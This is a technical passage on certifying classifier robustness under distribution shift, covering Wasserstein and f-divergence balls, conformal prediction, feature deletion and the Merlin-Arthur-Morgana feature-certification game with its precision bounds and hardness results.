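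Verification software can compute an upper bound on L_f by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. This bound may be far above the true value, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of weights. Exact verification can take time exponential in the number of ReLUs. The paper also suggests dividing the range of the network's output over a region by the region's radius, which is unsafe because it can underestimate the sensitivity. For example, if the output rises by 0.1 over a width of 0.001 and is flat elsewhere in a region of radius 1, this method gives a sensitivity of 0.1, but the true value is 100.

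Pointwise certificates lead to a similar bound for the error itself. If examples move by ρ on average, at most a share ρ/r of them can move further than r. Every other example from T lies within r of its partner in D, so

error on T ≤ share of D misclassified or without a certificate at radius r + ρ/r

At r = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, the shift adds 0.2, the same as with a sensitivity of 20. If the same share of examples is certified at a radius of 0.5, the shift adds only 0.02.

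These bounds fail if the labelling rule changes. The February 2026 paper gives an example in which every label is 0 in D and 1 in T, and the classifier always outputs 0. The classifier has no sensitivity and the inputs hardly move, but its error rises from 0 to 1. The paper rules this out by assuming covariate shift.

That assumption is too weak for the theorem. Suppose an input of 0 always has label 0 and an input of 0.01 always has label 1. All the examples in D are at 0 and all those in T are at 0.01. D and T share the same labelling rule, their inputs are 0.01 apart, and a classifier that always answers 0 has zero sensitivity. By the theorem, its error on T should be 0, but it is 1. The proof goes wrong when it compares the loss at two inputs, because it uses the first input's label probabilities for both.

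The bound is correct if each example keeps its label as it moves. The paper's worked example treats labels this way, and the infinite cost on label changes enforces it. One can also repair the theorem by assuming that label probabilities change by at most K per unit of input and adding K to the sensitivity. In the counterexample, K is at least 100, and the repaired bound is 1.

### Reweighting examples instead of moving them

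Changes in proportions call for another kind of ball. An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio r between the probabilities they give each example:

D_f(Q, D) = E_D[ f(r) ]

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence. An adversary limited to a ball of radius δ can reweight the existing examples but cannot create new examples. Such reweighting seems a natural way to prepare for more night scenes.

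Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that in classification it can simply lead back to the ordinary classifier. An example counts as either right or wrong, so the adversary does best by giving all wrong examples the same higher weight. If the ordinary error is e, the worst case under the Pearson divergence is

e + √( δ e (1 − e) )

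until it reaches 1. This depends on e alone and rises with it, so the classifier with the lowest error on D also has the lowest worst-case error. The same reasoning applies to robust error, since an attack on an example either succeeds or fails. Minimising the worst case over this ball would therefore return the optimal robust classifier for D, with the same weaknesses on T.

Developers train with a smooth substitute for the error, but this does not clearly avoid the problem. Hu and colleagues show that if the classifier can be any function, worst-case training with common losses still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the Bayes classifier for D. For real networks with a single output, ordinary training with a steeper loss can settle at any point where worst-case training settles. The steeper loss gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses, which makes the classifier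 more sensitive to outliers and mislabelled examples.

The adversary has too much freedom, because it can increase the weight of exactly those examples that a given classifier gets wrong, even if they have nothing else in common. To limit this, Hu and colleagues sort the examples into groups, such as classes, places or times of collection, and let the adversary reweight only whole groups. If δ is small enough, the worst-case error under the Pearson divergence is then the ordinary error plus √δ times the standard deviation of the error across groups, so changing the groups' proportions does not increase the error of a classifier that does equally well on every group.

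In the earlier comparison of features, a robust spurious feature matches the label in 90% of D and half of T, and a robust core feature matches it in 70% of both. Let one group contain the examples in which the spurious feature matches the label and the other group contain the rest. T lies within the ball if δ is at least 1.78, and at that radius the worst-case robust errors are:

| Feature the classifier uses | Robust error on D | Worst case, any reweighting | Worst case, reweighting of groups |
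|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Core | 30% | 91% | 30% |

A model trained against any reweighting uses the spurious feature, while one trained against reweighted groups uses the core feature. The second method requires someone to notice the spurious feature and mark it in the training data, and D must contain some examples in which that feature does not match the label.

Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, with groups defined by class and a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5. Group reweighting gave a lower worst-case error than ordinary training on seven of them. On a dataset of printed letters, it lowered the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. Unrestricted reweighting lowered the worst-case error only to 34.7%. The tests did not include attacks on the inputs.

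### Choosing the distance and the radius

Each type of ball suits some shifts and misses others:

| Ball around D | Shift it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| W∞ | A small change to every input | A single distant kind of input, however rare, puts T outside |
| W₁ or W₂ | Small changes on average, with some large ones | More night scenes count as a very large shift |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | Small changes plus a limited share of new inputs | The whole share of new inputs is added to the error |
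| f-divergence | New proportions of existing inputs | It excludes new inputs, and training can return the ordinary classifier |
| f-divergence over groups | New proportions of known groups | Someone must name the right groups, and the inputs within each must stay the same |

If the radius is too small, T lies outside the ball and the guarantee does not apply. If it is too large, the certificate becomes useless, and training may reduce accuracy to protect against distributions that will never occur.

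Measuring the radius is hard for images. Bai and colleagues cite a result that the expected distance between a distribution and a sample of N examples shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), where n is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072, so going from one image to 50,000 reduces this factor by only 0.35%, and halving it would take 2^3072 times as many images. Two samples from the same source therefore look far apart, and a radius measured from them would on average be much too large.

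Missing labels cause an error in the other direction. Without labels from T, a user can measure only how far the inputs move. The distance that requires each input to keep its label as it moves is at least as large, and it is infinite in the counterexample above. A user who knows what causes the shift can instead use that knowledge to set the radius, for example by photographing the same scenes with the old and new cameras. This gives pairs of images with known labels, but it accounts only for the change of camera.

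### Prediction sets under shift

Comparing a single number for each example avoids the difficulty of measuring distances between images. Conformal prediction does this to produce prediction sets, which are lists of classes that contain the right one at a guaranteed rate. The number is a score, commonly 1 minus the probability that the network gives to a class. The developers compute the score for the true class of each of K fresh labelled examples, called the calibration set, and pick a threshold that most of these scores fall below. For a new input, the prediction set contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

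Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that both methods correct the same threshold for sampling error. Suppose the sets should contain the right class at least 90% of the time, and the developers accept a 5% risk that an unlucky calibration set breaks this promise. Simply taking the score that 90% of the calibration examples fall below would break it far more often. Conformal prediction chooses a higher percentage. In its simplest version this is

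90% + √( log(1/0.05) / (2K) )

or 93.9% for 1,000 examples. Distributionally robust optimisation keeps the 90% and adds a radius to the score found there.

The conformal correction works for any distribution of scores, as long as the calibration and test examples come from the same source. With too few examples, the required percentage is so high that the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains all classes. The simplest version needs 170 examples for these targets, while a version based on exact binomial probabilities needs 29. For a hit rate of 99%, they need 15,178 and 299 examples, respectively.

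The robust method always gives a finite threshold, but a proven radius requires a lower bound on the density of the scores, which developers rarely know. In practice they tune the radius, and Long and colleagues point out that this gives up the guarantee for the true distribution. A tuned radius can still give a more accurate threshold than conformal prediction. In a simulation with 1,000 exponentially distributed scores, the correct threshold was 2.30, the simplest conformal version gave 2.80 on average, and a tuned radius gave 2.48. The researchers could confirm that this radius met the target because they knew the true distribution. Long and colleagues recommend conformal prediction as the default when there is no shift.

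To cover shifts that move no score by more than η (a W∞ ball in the space of scores), they add η to the conformal threshold. The same correction can cover attacks on inputs. If the score changes by at most L per unit of input change, a shift of s followed by an attack of ε can raise it by at most L(s + ε), so η can be set to that value. For L = 20 and s + ε = 0.01, η is 0.2. If the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold for 1,000 examples then rises from about 0.94 to 1.14, and every set contains all classes. For L = 2, it rises only to 0.96.

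Long and colleagues also treat Lévy–Prokhorov shifts, in which a share τ of the scores may move any distance. The developers then have to raise the percentage by τ and add η to the score. This also covers changes in the labelling rule, because relabelling an image changes the score of its true class. Relabelling 5% of the images counts towards τ in the same way as replacing 5% with new scenes.

Measuring η or τ for a natural shift requires labelled examples from T, because each score depends on the true class. A developer who can get 29 such examples could calibrate on T directly and reach the 90% target with the binomial version. The threshold would be the highest of the 29 scores, plus Lε if an attacker may alter the inputs.

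## Bounding the worst case over all feature sets

A ball around D limits how far examples may move or how much their frequencies may change. We can also define the worst case in terms of features, by letting an adversary choose which parts of each input the classifier sees. This adversary can imitate a T in which a useful feature has disappeared, but not one in which a misleading feature has become more common.

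### Deleting the most useful features

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained classifiers assuming that some features would be missing later. For example, the word "hurricane" may be a strong sign of spam when developers collect their emails but almost never appear a few months later. Globerson and Roweis modeled this with an adversary that can set as many as K features of each input to zero.

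Their classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and answers with the sign of the total. With labels of +1 and −1, the product times the label is the feature's contribution to the right answer. The loss is 1 minus the sum of the contributions, or zero if that sum is above 1. The adversary does the most damage by deleting the K largest contributions, so

worst-case loss = max( 0, 1 − sum of all contributions + sum of the K largest )

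Suppose three words in a spam email contribute 1.5, 0.3 and 0.3. Their sum is 2.1 and the loss is zero, but deleting the first word leaves 0.6 and a loss of 0.4. If each word contributed 0.7 instead, the sum would still be 2.1, but deleting any one word would leave 1.4 and no loss. Training against this adversary therefore spreads the weight over several features.

The best weights are the solution to a quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly, so training does not depend on a search that might miss the worst deletion. The number of variables is roughly the number of examples times the number of features. Globerson and Roweis considered about 1,000 examples and 1,000 features feasible.

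If every example in T is an example from D with at most K features erased, the average loss on T is at most the worst-case loss on D. Hu and colleagues therefore class the method as distributionally robust learning, with the set of possible distributions defined by deletions instead of a ball. The method covers the case in which the same word vanishes from every email, as well as an adversary that deletes different words from each one. Globerson and Roweis also considered a weaker adversary that must delete the same K features from every example, but found no efficient way to compute the most damaging set. With 57 words and K = 10, there are about 43 billion sets to try.

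They tested the method on pairs of MNIST digits, with 50 training images per digit. As they removed up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random, its error rose less than that of an ordinary support vector machine, which uses the same loss without the adversary. On a public collection of spam, it did better even on unaltered emails. However, they chose K using held-out data that had lost as many features as the test data, so they already knew roughly how T would differ from D. The worst deletions can also remove the features that distinguish the classes, and in one of their examples, deleting 50 pixels made a 5 look much like a 3. Dekel and Shamir, in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, later approximated a problem of this kind with a linear program and proved bounds on the resulting risk.

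Deletion addresses only part of the boat problem. The adversary can erase water from photographs of boats, which can reduce the classifier's reliance on water. But the errors in T come from water in photographs without boats, and deletion cannot add water to such photographs.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

In Wäldchen and colleagues' setup, Morgana, the adversary introduced earlier, shows Arthur only a single feature of the input, such as a patch or a small set of pixels. Merlin, Arthur's helper, does the same. The names and the idea come from interactive proofs in computer science, where a verifier checks claims from a prover it does not trust.

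Formally, Merlin is a function M that assigns to each input x a feature M(x) contained in x, and Morgana is another such function. Arthur is a function A that assigns to each feature one of the two classes or "Don't know!". If D_l is the part of D that belongs to class l, then

Completeness error ε_c = max over l of Pr[ A(M(x)) ≠ l ], for x ~ D_l

Soundness error ε_s = max over l of Pr[ A(Morgana's feature) = the other class ], for x ~ D_l

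If Arthur answers "Don't know!", this counts as a failure for Merlin but not as a success for Morgana. Arthur could reduce the soundness error to zero by never naming a class, but the completeness error would then be 100%.

Without Morgana, a low completeness error would mean little. Suppose that every photograph of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur the sea whenever there is a boat and the sky whenever there is an island. Arthur would always be right, even though neither feature has anything to do with the class, because he and Merlin would be using the features as a code. Morgana breaks the code by showing the sky in a photograph of a boat. Arthur then has to answer "Don't know!" to both features, and Merlin has to find a feature that does relate to the class.

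Precision measures whether a feature really indicates a class:

precision of z for class l = Pr_D[ class l | the input contains z ]

Merlin's average precision is the precision of the feature he selects for an input's own class, averaged over inputs from D. When the classes are equally common, an uninformative feature has a precision of 1/2, and an average precision of 0.95 means that Merlin's features carry, on average, at least 0.71 of the possible 1 bit of information about the class.

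The precision of large features is usually impossible to measure directly, because a patch big enough to identify a boat will rarely appear twice in the same dataset. Completeness and soundness are much easier to measure, since this only requires counting Arthur's mistakes on a test set. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore try to derive a bound on precision from these two error rates.

### The min-max theorem

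Their first result assumes an optimal Morgana, who finds a misleading feature whenever the input contains one. For a given Merlin, let ε_M be the lowest share of inputs on which Arthur can fail against her, where failing means that either Merlin does not get the right answer or Morgana gets the wrong one:

ε_M = min over Arthurs of [ max over Morganas of Pr_D[ Arthur fails on x ] ]

The theorem states that one can remove a share of the data no larger than ε_M so that every feature Merlin selects has a precision of 1 on the remaining inputs.

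The proof starts with the best Arthur and removes the inputs on which he fails. For any remaining input y, Arthur must name y's class when he sees z, the feature Merlin selects for y, because otherwise y would have been removed. If another remaining input x, from the other class, also contained z, Morgana could show Arthur z when the input is x, and he would name the wrong class. But then x would have been removed too. So among the remaining inputs, z appears in only one class.

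The proof makes no assumption about how Merlin chooses features or how they are distributed. Its weakness is that it covers only the remaining inputs. Merlin's average precision on all of D can be as low as 50% even when Arthur fails on only 1% of the data, so a 1% failure rate does not guarantee 99% precision.

### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues demonstrate this with a dataset of 14 equally likely images. Six images each show a different fish, six each show a different fruit, one shows all six fish, and one shows all six fruits. The first class is "one fish or many fruits" and the second is "one fruit or many fish". Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever he can, and Arthur takes a fish as proof of the first class and a fruit as proof of the second.

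| Images | Class | Merlin shows | Arthur's answer | Can Morgana fool Arthur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with one fish each | First | The fish | Right | No |
| One with six fruits | First | A fruit | Wrong | Yes |
| Six with one fruit each | Second | The fruit | Right | No |
| One with six fish | Second | A fish | Wrong | Yes |

Arthur fails on one image in seven in each class, so the completeness and soundness errors are both 1/7. Yet no single feature indicates the class, because each fish and each fruit appears in exactly two images, one from each class, and so has precision 1/2. Removing the two crowded images, as the theorem allows, leaves twelve in which fish appear only in the first class and fruit only in the second.

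The strategy works because the presence of a fish predicts the class well, even though the presence of any particular fish does not. Six of the seven images that contain a fish belong to the first class. In the second class, all the fish are in the same image, so Morgana can exploit them in only that image. With a thousand fish and a thousand fruits instead of six of each, both errors would fall to about 0.1%, but the precision would still be 1/2.

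### Asymmetric feature correlation

The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures how badly this can go wrong. Take any set F of features, and consider only the inputs that contain at least one of them. For a feature z in F and a class l, compare how often z occurs among those inputs in each class:

κ_l(z, F) = Pr[ x contains z | x is in the other class ] / Pr[ x contains z | x is in class l ]

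If F is the set of all fish and l is the first class, the other class has only one such image, and a given fish occurs in it, so the fish's frequency there is 1. The same fish occurs in one in six such images in class l, so the ratio is 1 / (1/6) = 6.

An input may contain several features from F, in which case the definition uses the one with the highest ratio. It then averages over the inputs of class l that contain a feature from F, and takes the worst case over both classes and all sets of features:

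κ = max over l, max over F of E_y[ max over z in F contained in y of κ_l(z, F) ]

For fish and fruit, κ is 6. The maximum over F is necessary because nobody knows in advance which features Merlin will use as a code, but it makes κ very hard to compute. The 12 features here form 4,095 non-empty sets, and each additional feature roughly doubles that number.

The quantity κ cannot exceed K, the largest number of features in any one input (a different K from the number of deletions above). In the average over y, each feature counts in proportion to how often it has the highest ratio, which is at most how often it occurs. Each feature in an input of the other class therefore adds at most 1 to κ, and no input contains more than K features. In the fish-and-fruit dataset, the crowded images contain six features each, so the limit is exact.

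For real images, K depends on what counts as a feature. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it contains at most 784 square patches of a fixed size. If Merlin may select any ten pixels, the image contains about 2 × 10²² features, and the limit is useless. Wäldchen and colleagues construct datasets in which κ itself grows exponentially with the number of pixels. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the same game to concepts instead of pixels, with Merlin and Morgana each selecting a fixed number of them. With 100 concepts, K would be at most 100 if each selects one, and at most 161,700 if each selects three.

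Wäldchen and colleagues say they cannot currently confirm that a dataset has a small κ. They give two reasons to think that Merlin and Arthur will rarely exploit a large κ. The first is that the code must work on new images as well as the training images, which rules out very intricate sets of pixels. The second is that finding a suitable set may be computationally hard. The first reason offers no protection against bias, because the new images also come from D, and the second is a conjecture.

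κ also matters in other games of this kind. In one design, a program sends part of an image to a cooperative classifier and the rest to an adversarial one, and tries to leave the second unable to tell the class. Fish and fruit defeat this design too, because only the two crowded images leave anything for the adversarial classifier to use. In a debate, where Arthur sees a feature from Merlin and one from Morgana together, uninformative features can do even better. Wäldchen and colleagues give a dataset in which Arthur is always right, because the features, together with an agreed rule for choosing them, identify the image.

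### The bound on precision

With κ, one can bound Merlin's average precision on all of D. For an optimal Morgana, Wäldchen and colleagues prove (Lemma B.2) that

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − κε_s / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/B)

where B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one.

F is the set of all features with which Merlin convinces Arthur of class l. At least a fraction 1 − ε_c of the inputs in class l contain a feature from F, because Merlin succeeds that often. At most a fraction ε_s of the inputs in the other class do, because an optimal Morgana would use any such feature to fool Arthur. The share of inputs containing any feature from F is therefore at most ε_s / (1 − ε_c) times as large in the other class as in class l. By the definition of κ, the same ratio for a single feature is on average at most κ times as large as the ratio for the whole set. Bayes' theorem converts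 the single-feature ratio into a precision, and subtracting ε_c accounts for the inputs on which Merlin fails.

For fish and fruit, the ratio for the whole set is (1/7) / (6/7), or 1/6. Multiplying by κ = 6 gives 1, which means that a single fish may be just as common in one class as in the other. The complete formula gives

1 − 1/7 − (6/7) / (6/7 + 6/7) = 5/14

or about 0.36, compared with a true average precision of 0.5. With n fish and n fruits the bound is 1/2 − 1/(n + 1), so it approaches the true value as n grows, and no general bound of this form could be much better.

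If both errors are 5% and the classes are balanced, the guarantee depends on κ as follows:

| κ | Guaranteed average precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.23 |

When κ is above about 15, the bound no longer excludes useless features. With a completeness error of 5%, a developer who knows only that κ is at most 784 would need a soundness error of about 0.006% to guarantee an average precision of 0.9. To establish that error with 95% confidence, Morgana would have to fail on every one of about 47,000 test images in each class.

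### How bias defeats an optimal Morgana

Morgana can only show Arthur features that the input contains, however good she is. If D has few images in which a misleading feature appears in the wrong class, she has few chances to use it.

Suppose boats appear in half of all images, and Merlin may show only the background, which is either water or land. Water appears in 95% of the boat images in both D and T. It appears in 5% of the images without boats in D, but in 60% of them in T. Arthur takes water as proof of a boat and land as proof that there is none.

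| | D | T |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness error | 5% | 60% |
| Share of boats among images with water | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Merlin's average precision | 0.905 | 0.588 |

Nothing seems wrong on D, where the completeness and soundness errors are both 5% and κ is 1 because every image contains exactly one feature. The bound guarantees an average precision of at least 0.90, just below the true value. On T, the completeness error also rises to 60%, because Merlin has no land to show in most images without boats.

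A more powerful Morgana would not have exposed the problem. She already fools Arthur in every image in D that has water and no boat, and the other 95% of images without boats contain no water for her to show. In *Lecture 13*, the notes of an MIT course, Zhao and Kang (2026) write that a sound Arthur will refuse to guess if Merlin shows him only the sea. This is true of the boats and islands, where the sea is equally common in both classes, but not of a dataset in which water nearly always comes with a boat. Wäldchen and colleagues warn that their adversary prevents misleading correlations only in what Merlin chooses to show, and that correlations in the original data may remain.

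The best Arthur for D may accept water as proof of a boat even when Merlin can usually show an entirely reliable feature. Suppose that Merlin can now also show a hull, which is visible in 85% of boat images, whether or not there is water, and in no other images. Suppose too that every image without a boat contains some object, such as a car, that proves there is no boat. If Arthur accepts only hulls as proof of a boat, he fails on 15% of boat images and on none of the others, or 7.5% overall. If he accepts both hulls and water, he fails on 0.75% of boat images and 5% of the others, or 2.9% overall. The best Arthur for D therefore accepts both, but on T he fails on 30.4% of all images, while the Arthur who accepts only hulls still fails on 7.5%.

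Requiring a lower soundness error can help. If the developers require at most 1% on D, Arthur has to stop accepting water as evidence of a boat and rely on the hull instead. But this works only because D contains some images with water and no boat. If it contained none, accepting water would cause no soundness error on D, and Arthur could still accept it under even the strictest requirement.

### Informative or misrepresented

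The bias d(z) of a feature is the gap between its precision in D and in T, which for water is 0.95 − 0.61, or 0.34. Wäldchen and colleagues use it to extend their guarantee to the true distribution (Lemma B.5). Let q be the most by which Merlin's average precision can fall short of 1 according to the bound above:

q = ε_c + κε_s / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/B)

For any δ between 0 and 1, a share of at least 1 − q/δ of the inputs x from D then satisfy

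precision of M(x) on T ≥ 1 − δ − d(M(x))

The proof first applies Markov's inequality. If the precision falls short of 1 by at most q on average, it falls short by more than δ for at most a fraction q/δ of the inputs. For the other inputs, the precision on D is at least 1 − δ, and moving from D to T changes it by at most the feature's bias.

In the background example, q is 0.1. With δ = 0.25, the lemma implies that for at least 60% of inputs, Merlin's feature has a precision of at least 0.75 on D. If the feature is water, its precision on T is at least 0.75 − 0.34 = 0.41, and the actual value is 0.61. The two error rates come from a finite test set, so in practice q also needs an allowance for sampling error.

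If Morgana is not optimal, κ in the formula for q becomes κ/α, where α is her success rate relative to Merlin's. The preprint's lemma has κα instead, but it follows directly from a theorem that has κ/α. Only κ/α makes sense, because a weaker Morgana should give a weaker guarantee.

Wäldchen and colleagues read the lemma as saying that a selected feature is either informative or misrepresented in the dataset. A reviewer who sees Merlin justify "boat" with a patch of water therefore has a reason to suspect the dataset that an ordinary accuracy figure would not provide. But this reading assumes that q is small, and therefore that κε_s is small too. In the fish-and-fruit dataset, q is 9/14, and every fish is uninformative even if D and T are identical. A developer who does not know κ cannot rule out that a selected feature is uninformative even though the dataset represents it correctly.

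The lemma also does not give a value for d(z). Estimating it requires labelled images from T that contain the feature. About 100 images with water would be enough to estimate the share of boats among them to within roughly ten percentage points. Without this estimate, the lemma does not distinguish a water patch that really indicates boats from one that does so only in D.

Even a known bias does not determine the soundness error on T. Suppose boats appear in half the images in both D and T, and water appears in 19% of boat images and 1% of other images in D, but in 95% and 5% of them in T. The share of boats among images with water is 0.95 in both cases, so the bias is zero, but the soundness error, Morgana's success rate on images without boats, rises from 1% to 5%. The bias can also be large while the soundness error stays the same, if only the class proportions change. Suppose water appears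 in 95% of boat images and 5% of others under both distributions, but boats make up half of D and 5% of T. Then half the images with water in T show boats, so the bias is 0.45, but the soundness error is 5% under both distributions.

The lemma covers only features that Merlin selects on inputs from D. Suppose that no image in D contains a jetty, and that Arthur, a neural network, answers "boat" when shown one. This affects neither error rate on D, and Merlin never shows a jetty to a reviewer. In T, Morgana can use the jetty to fool Arthur in every picture of a harbour without boats. A reviewer may also overlook a feature because it seems sensible. Few people would question a hull as evidence of a boat, even if many of the hulls in T belong to wrecks or museum models that the labelling rule does not count as boats.

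## Replacing the optimal adversary with one that can be built

The bound on precision assumes that Morgana never misses a misleading feature and that the developers know κ, the asymmetric feature correlation. Neither assumption holds for ordinary images. Hu and colleagues found that an adversary that may reweight any example is too powerful to be useful in training, whereas the problem with an optimal Morgana is that nobody can run it.

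### Searching for misleading features

An optimal Morgana tries features until one fools Arthur or none is left. This is possible for small tables of data. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a public census dataset with 14 attributes per person, such as education and weekly working hours. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven attributes, or 9,907 if Morgana may also show fewer. Trying them all on 10,000 people takes about 100 million runs of Arthur, which can finish in minutes if Arthur is a small network. But trying every set of ten pixels in a single MNIST image would take around 700,000 years, even at a billion sets per second.

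Wäldchen and colleagues therefore built Morgana in two ways. The first uses a Frank-Wolfe optimiser, which lets every pixel be partly visible, adjusts the visibilities in up to 200 small steps to raise Arthur's loss, and then shows only the k most visible pixels. The second uses a U-Net, a neural network that predicts the whole selection in one pass. Merlin can be built either way too. The U-Net Morgana becomes hard to train once Arthur resists its attacks, and it then needs time to recover if Arthur becomes vulnerable again. The optimiser starts afresh on each image, so it can find a new weakness immediately.

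Either version may miss a feature that would fool Arthur. The measured soundness error can therefore be too low, just as accuracy under a weak attack can be too high.

### The relative success rate

Wäldchen and colleagues reply that Morgana doesn't need to be optimal. She only needs to find the features that Merlin uses, and to find them about as often as he does. Let F_l be the set of features with which Merlin convinces Arthur of class l. The relative success rate α is the smaller, over the two classes, of the ratio

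Pr[ Morgana gets Arthur to name l | x is in the other class and contains a feature from F_l ] / Pr[ Merlin gets Arthur to name l | x is in class l and contains a feature from F_l ]

Suppose Merlin always succeeds when an image of class l contains one of his features. Half the images in the other class also contain one, but Morgana finds it in only a tenth of those. The measured soundness error is then 5%, although an optimal Morgana would succeed on at least 50%. If the same holds with the classes swapped, α is 0.1, and dividing 5% by α recovers the 50%.

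The general result (Theorem 2.11) makes the same correction to the bound on Merlin's average precision:

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

The proof differs from the earlier one in only one step. A weaker Morgana exploits only some of the inputs in the other class that contain one of Merlin's features, so the limit on how common these inputs are, relative to class l, grows by a factor of 1/α. The bound applies to whatever programs the developers end up with, even if Arthur and Merlin are also suboptimal and training hasn't reached an equilibrium.

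With completeness and soundness errors of 5% and balanced classes, the guaranteed average precision is:

| α | κ = 1 | κ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Any value below 0.5 is compatible with useless features. Only the ratio κ/α matters, so a Morgana who is ten times less successful than Merlin weakens the guarantee as much as a tenfold increase in κ.

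If an image contains K features and Morgana tries n different ones at random, she finds a misleading feature with probability at least n/K, provided there is one, so α is at least n/K. (The paper mistakenly prints K/n.) With 784 patches and 200 tries, this lower limit is about 0.26. With sets of ten pixels, 200 tries give a limit of about 10⁻²⁰, which is too low to be a useful guarantee for random search.

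For other search methods, α is usually unknown. *Neural Concept Verifier* states that neither α nor κ can in general be estimated from data. Calculating α requires knowing which images in the other class contain any feature that Merlin might use. Developers can make a partial check by recording the features with which Merlin has succeeded and searching the other class for exact copies. An optimal Morgana would win on any image that contains such a copy. But large features rarely recur, so finding no copies proves little.

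This matters when the developer and the auditor are different parties. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine a company that uses Merlin and Arthur for hiring decisions, and an auditor who tests Arthur with a separate Morgana. If the company has more computing power than the auditor, Merlin may find features that the auditor's Morgana misses. They suggest giving Morgana more search steps or more starting points than Merlin.

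### When Morgana's task is harder than Merlin's

Wäldchen and colleagues give a dataset in which Merlin and Morgana have different success rates even though they use the same algorithm. It still seems reasonable to expect similar rates when the algorithm is the same, and the blog post *Interactive Classification 4* argues for this, though it grants that this may be hard to prove for neural networks.

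Each image in the first class has exactly k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number s. Each image in the second class has all the non-zero pixels of one image in the first class, plus many others. For example, with k = 3 and s = 20, an image in the first class might have the values 4, 7 and 9, and the corresponding image in the second class would have the same three pixels and hundreds more.

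For the first class, Merlin shows all the non-zero pixels, which takes no searching. For the second, he shows any k + 1 non-zero pixels. Arthur names the first class if the values add up to s, names the second if he sees k + 1 non-zero pixels, and otherwise answers "Don't know!". He is always right when Merlin chooses the pixels. Morgana cannot mislead him about an image in the first class, because it has too few non-zero pixels. To mislead him about an image in the second class, she has to find pixels in it that add up to s. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

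If Morgana never finds such pixels, both measured errors are zero. But Merlin's feature for an image in the first class also occurs in its partner, so its precision is 1/2. His features for the second class have a precision of 1, so the average is 0.75 if the classes are equally common. An optimal Morgana would have fooled Arthur on every image in the second class. Here α is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Giving Merlin and Morgana the same algorithm would not help, because the images in the first class contain only the pixels Merlin needs.

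But subset-sum problems are hard only when the numbers have many digits. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, a program can go through the 784 pixels of an MNIST-sized image one at a time and keep a list of the totals it can reach. This takes at most about 160 million simple steps, so a Morgana designed for this dataset would succeed, though a general-purpose optimiser might still fail. Wäldchen and colleagues expect the rest of the image to have little effect on how hard Morgana's search is in most real data, but they have not measured this.

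### Whether a large κ is hard to exploit

Even with a good Morgana, κ remains unknown, and in one of Wäldchen and colleagues' datasets it reaches its general upper limit, the number of features in one input. For example, images might have 20 pixels, with one class containing an image for every way of colouring ten of them red and the other containing a single all-red image. Each set of ten red pixels occurs in one image of each class, but the first class has 184,756 images and the second has one, so κ is at least 184,756. This number roughly doubles with each added pixel.

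Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, set out to prove the conjecture that Merlin and Arthur would find a large κ hard to exploit. He considers a Merlin and an Arthur who collude to make the precision of the features as low as possible while keeping the completeness and soundness errors within given limits. Morgana is optimal, and Arthur only decides whether to accept an input as a member of one class.

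The proof starts from the problem of finding the k points in a graph (a set of points, some of which are connected in pairs) with the most connections among them, which is known to be hard. Wäldchen creates one input outside the class for every point and two inputs in the class for every connection. Both inputs for a connection contain the same two features, one honest and one deceptive. The honest feature occurs in no other input, so its precision is 1. The deceptive feature also occurs in the two outside inputs for the points that the connection joins, so its precision is 1/2.

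Merlin must succeed on every input in the class, while Morgana may succeed on at most k inputs outside it. Six deceptive features expose twelve outside inputs if their connections share no endpoints, but only four if the connections link every pair among four points. The best deception therefore uses the most densely connected group of k points, and finding that group solves the original problem.

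No efficient algorithm finds the best deception for every dataset, assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved efficiently. Wäldchen also proves a limit on approximate solutions, assuming the Dense-vs-Random conjecture, which is roughly that no efficient algorithm can detect certain dense groups hidden in random graphs. With m features to choose from, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a shortfall (1 minus Merlin's average precision) within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the largest possible. For a million features, this factor is about 5.6, ignoring constants.

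If the colluding pair instead fix a low precision and try to minimize the soundness error to avoid an auditor's notice, the factor rises to about m^(1/4), or 32 for a million features. This version requires a stronger conjecture.

These results concern the hardest datasets, and Wäldchen acknowledges that a typical dataset may be much easier. Classification is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet neural networks do it routinely. He also points out that the factor is too small to make precision predictable from the measured errors. The true shortfall can be about m times as large as those errors suggest, so a factor of 5.6 makes little difference when there are a million features.

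He nevertheless concludes that Merlin's features will be far from uninformative, a stronger claim than the theorem supports. In the fish-and-fruit dataset, the deceptive strategy is simple and every feature is useless. Wäldchen's own paper has a similar example with letters and digits, where features with a precision of 1/2 give completeness and soundness errors of only 1/5. A network that can tell letters from digits could learn this strategy without solving a hard problem. The hardness result also doesn't protect against dataset bias, because where water has a high precision on D, Merlin can show it without deception.

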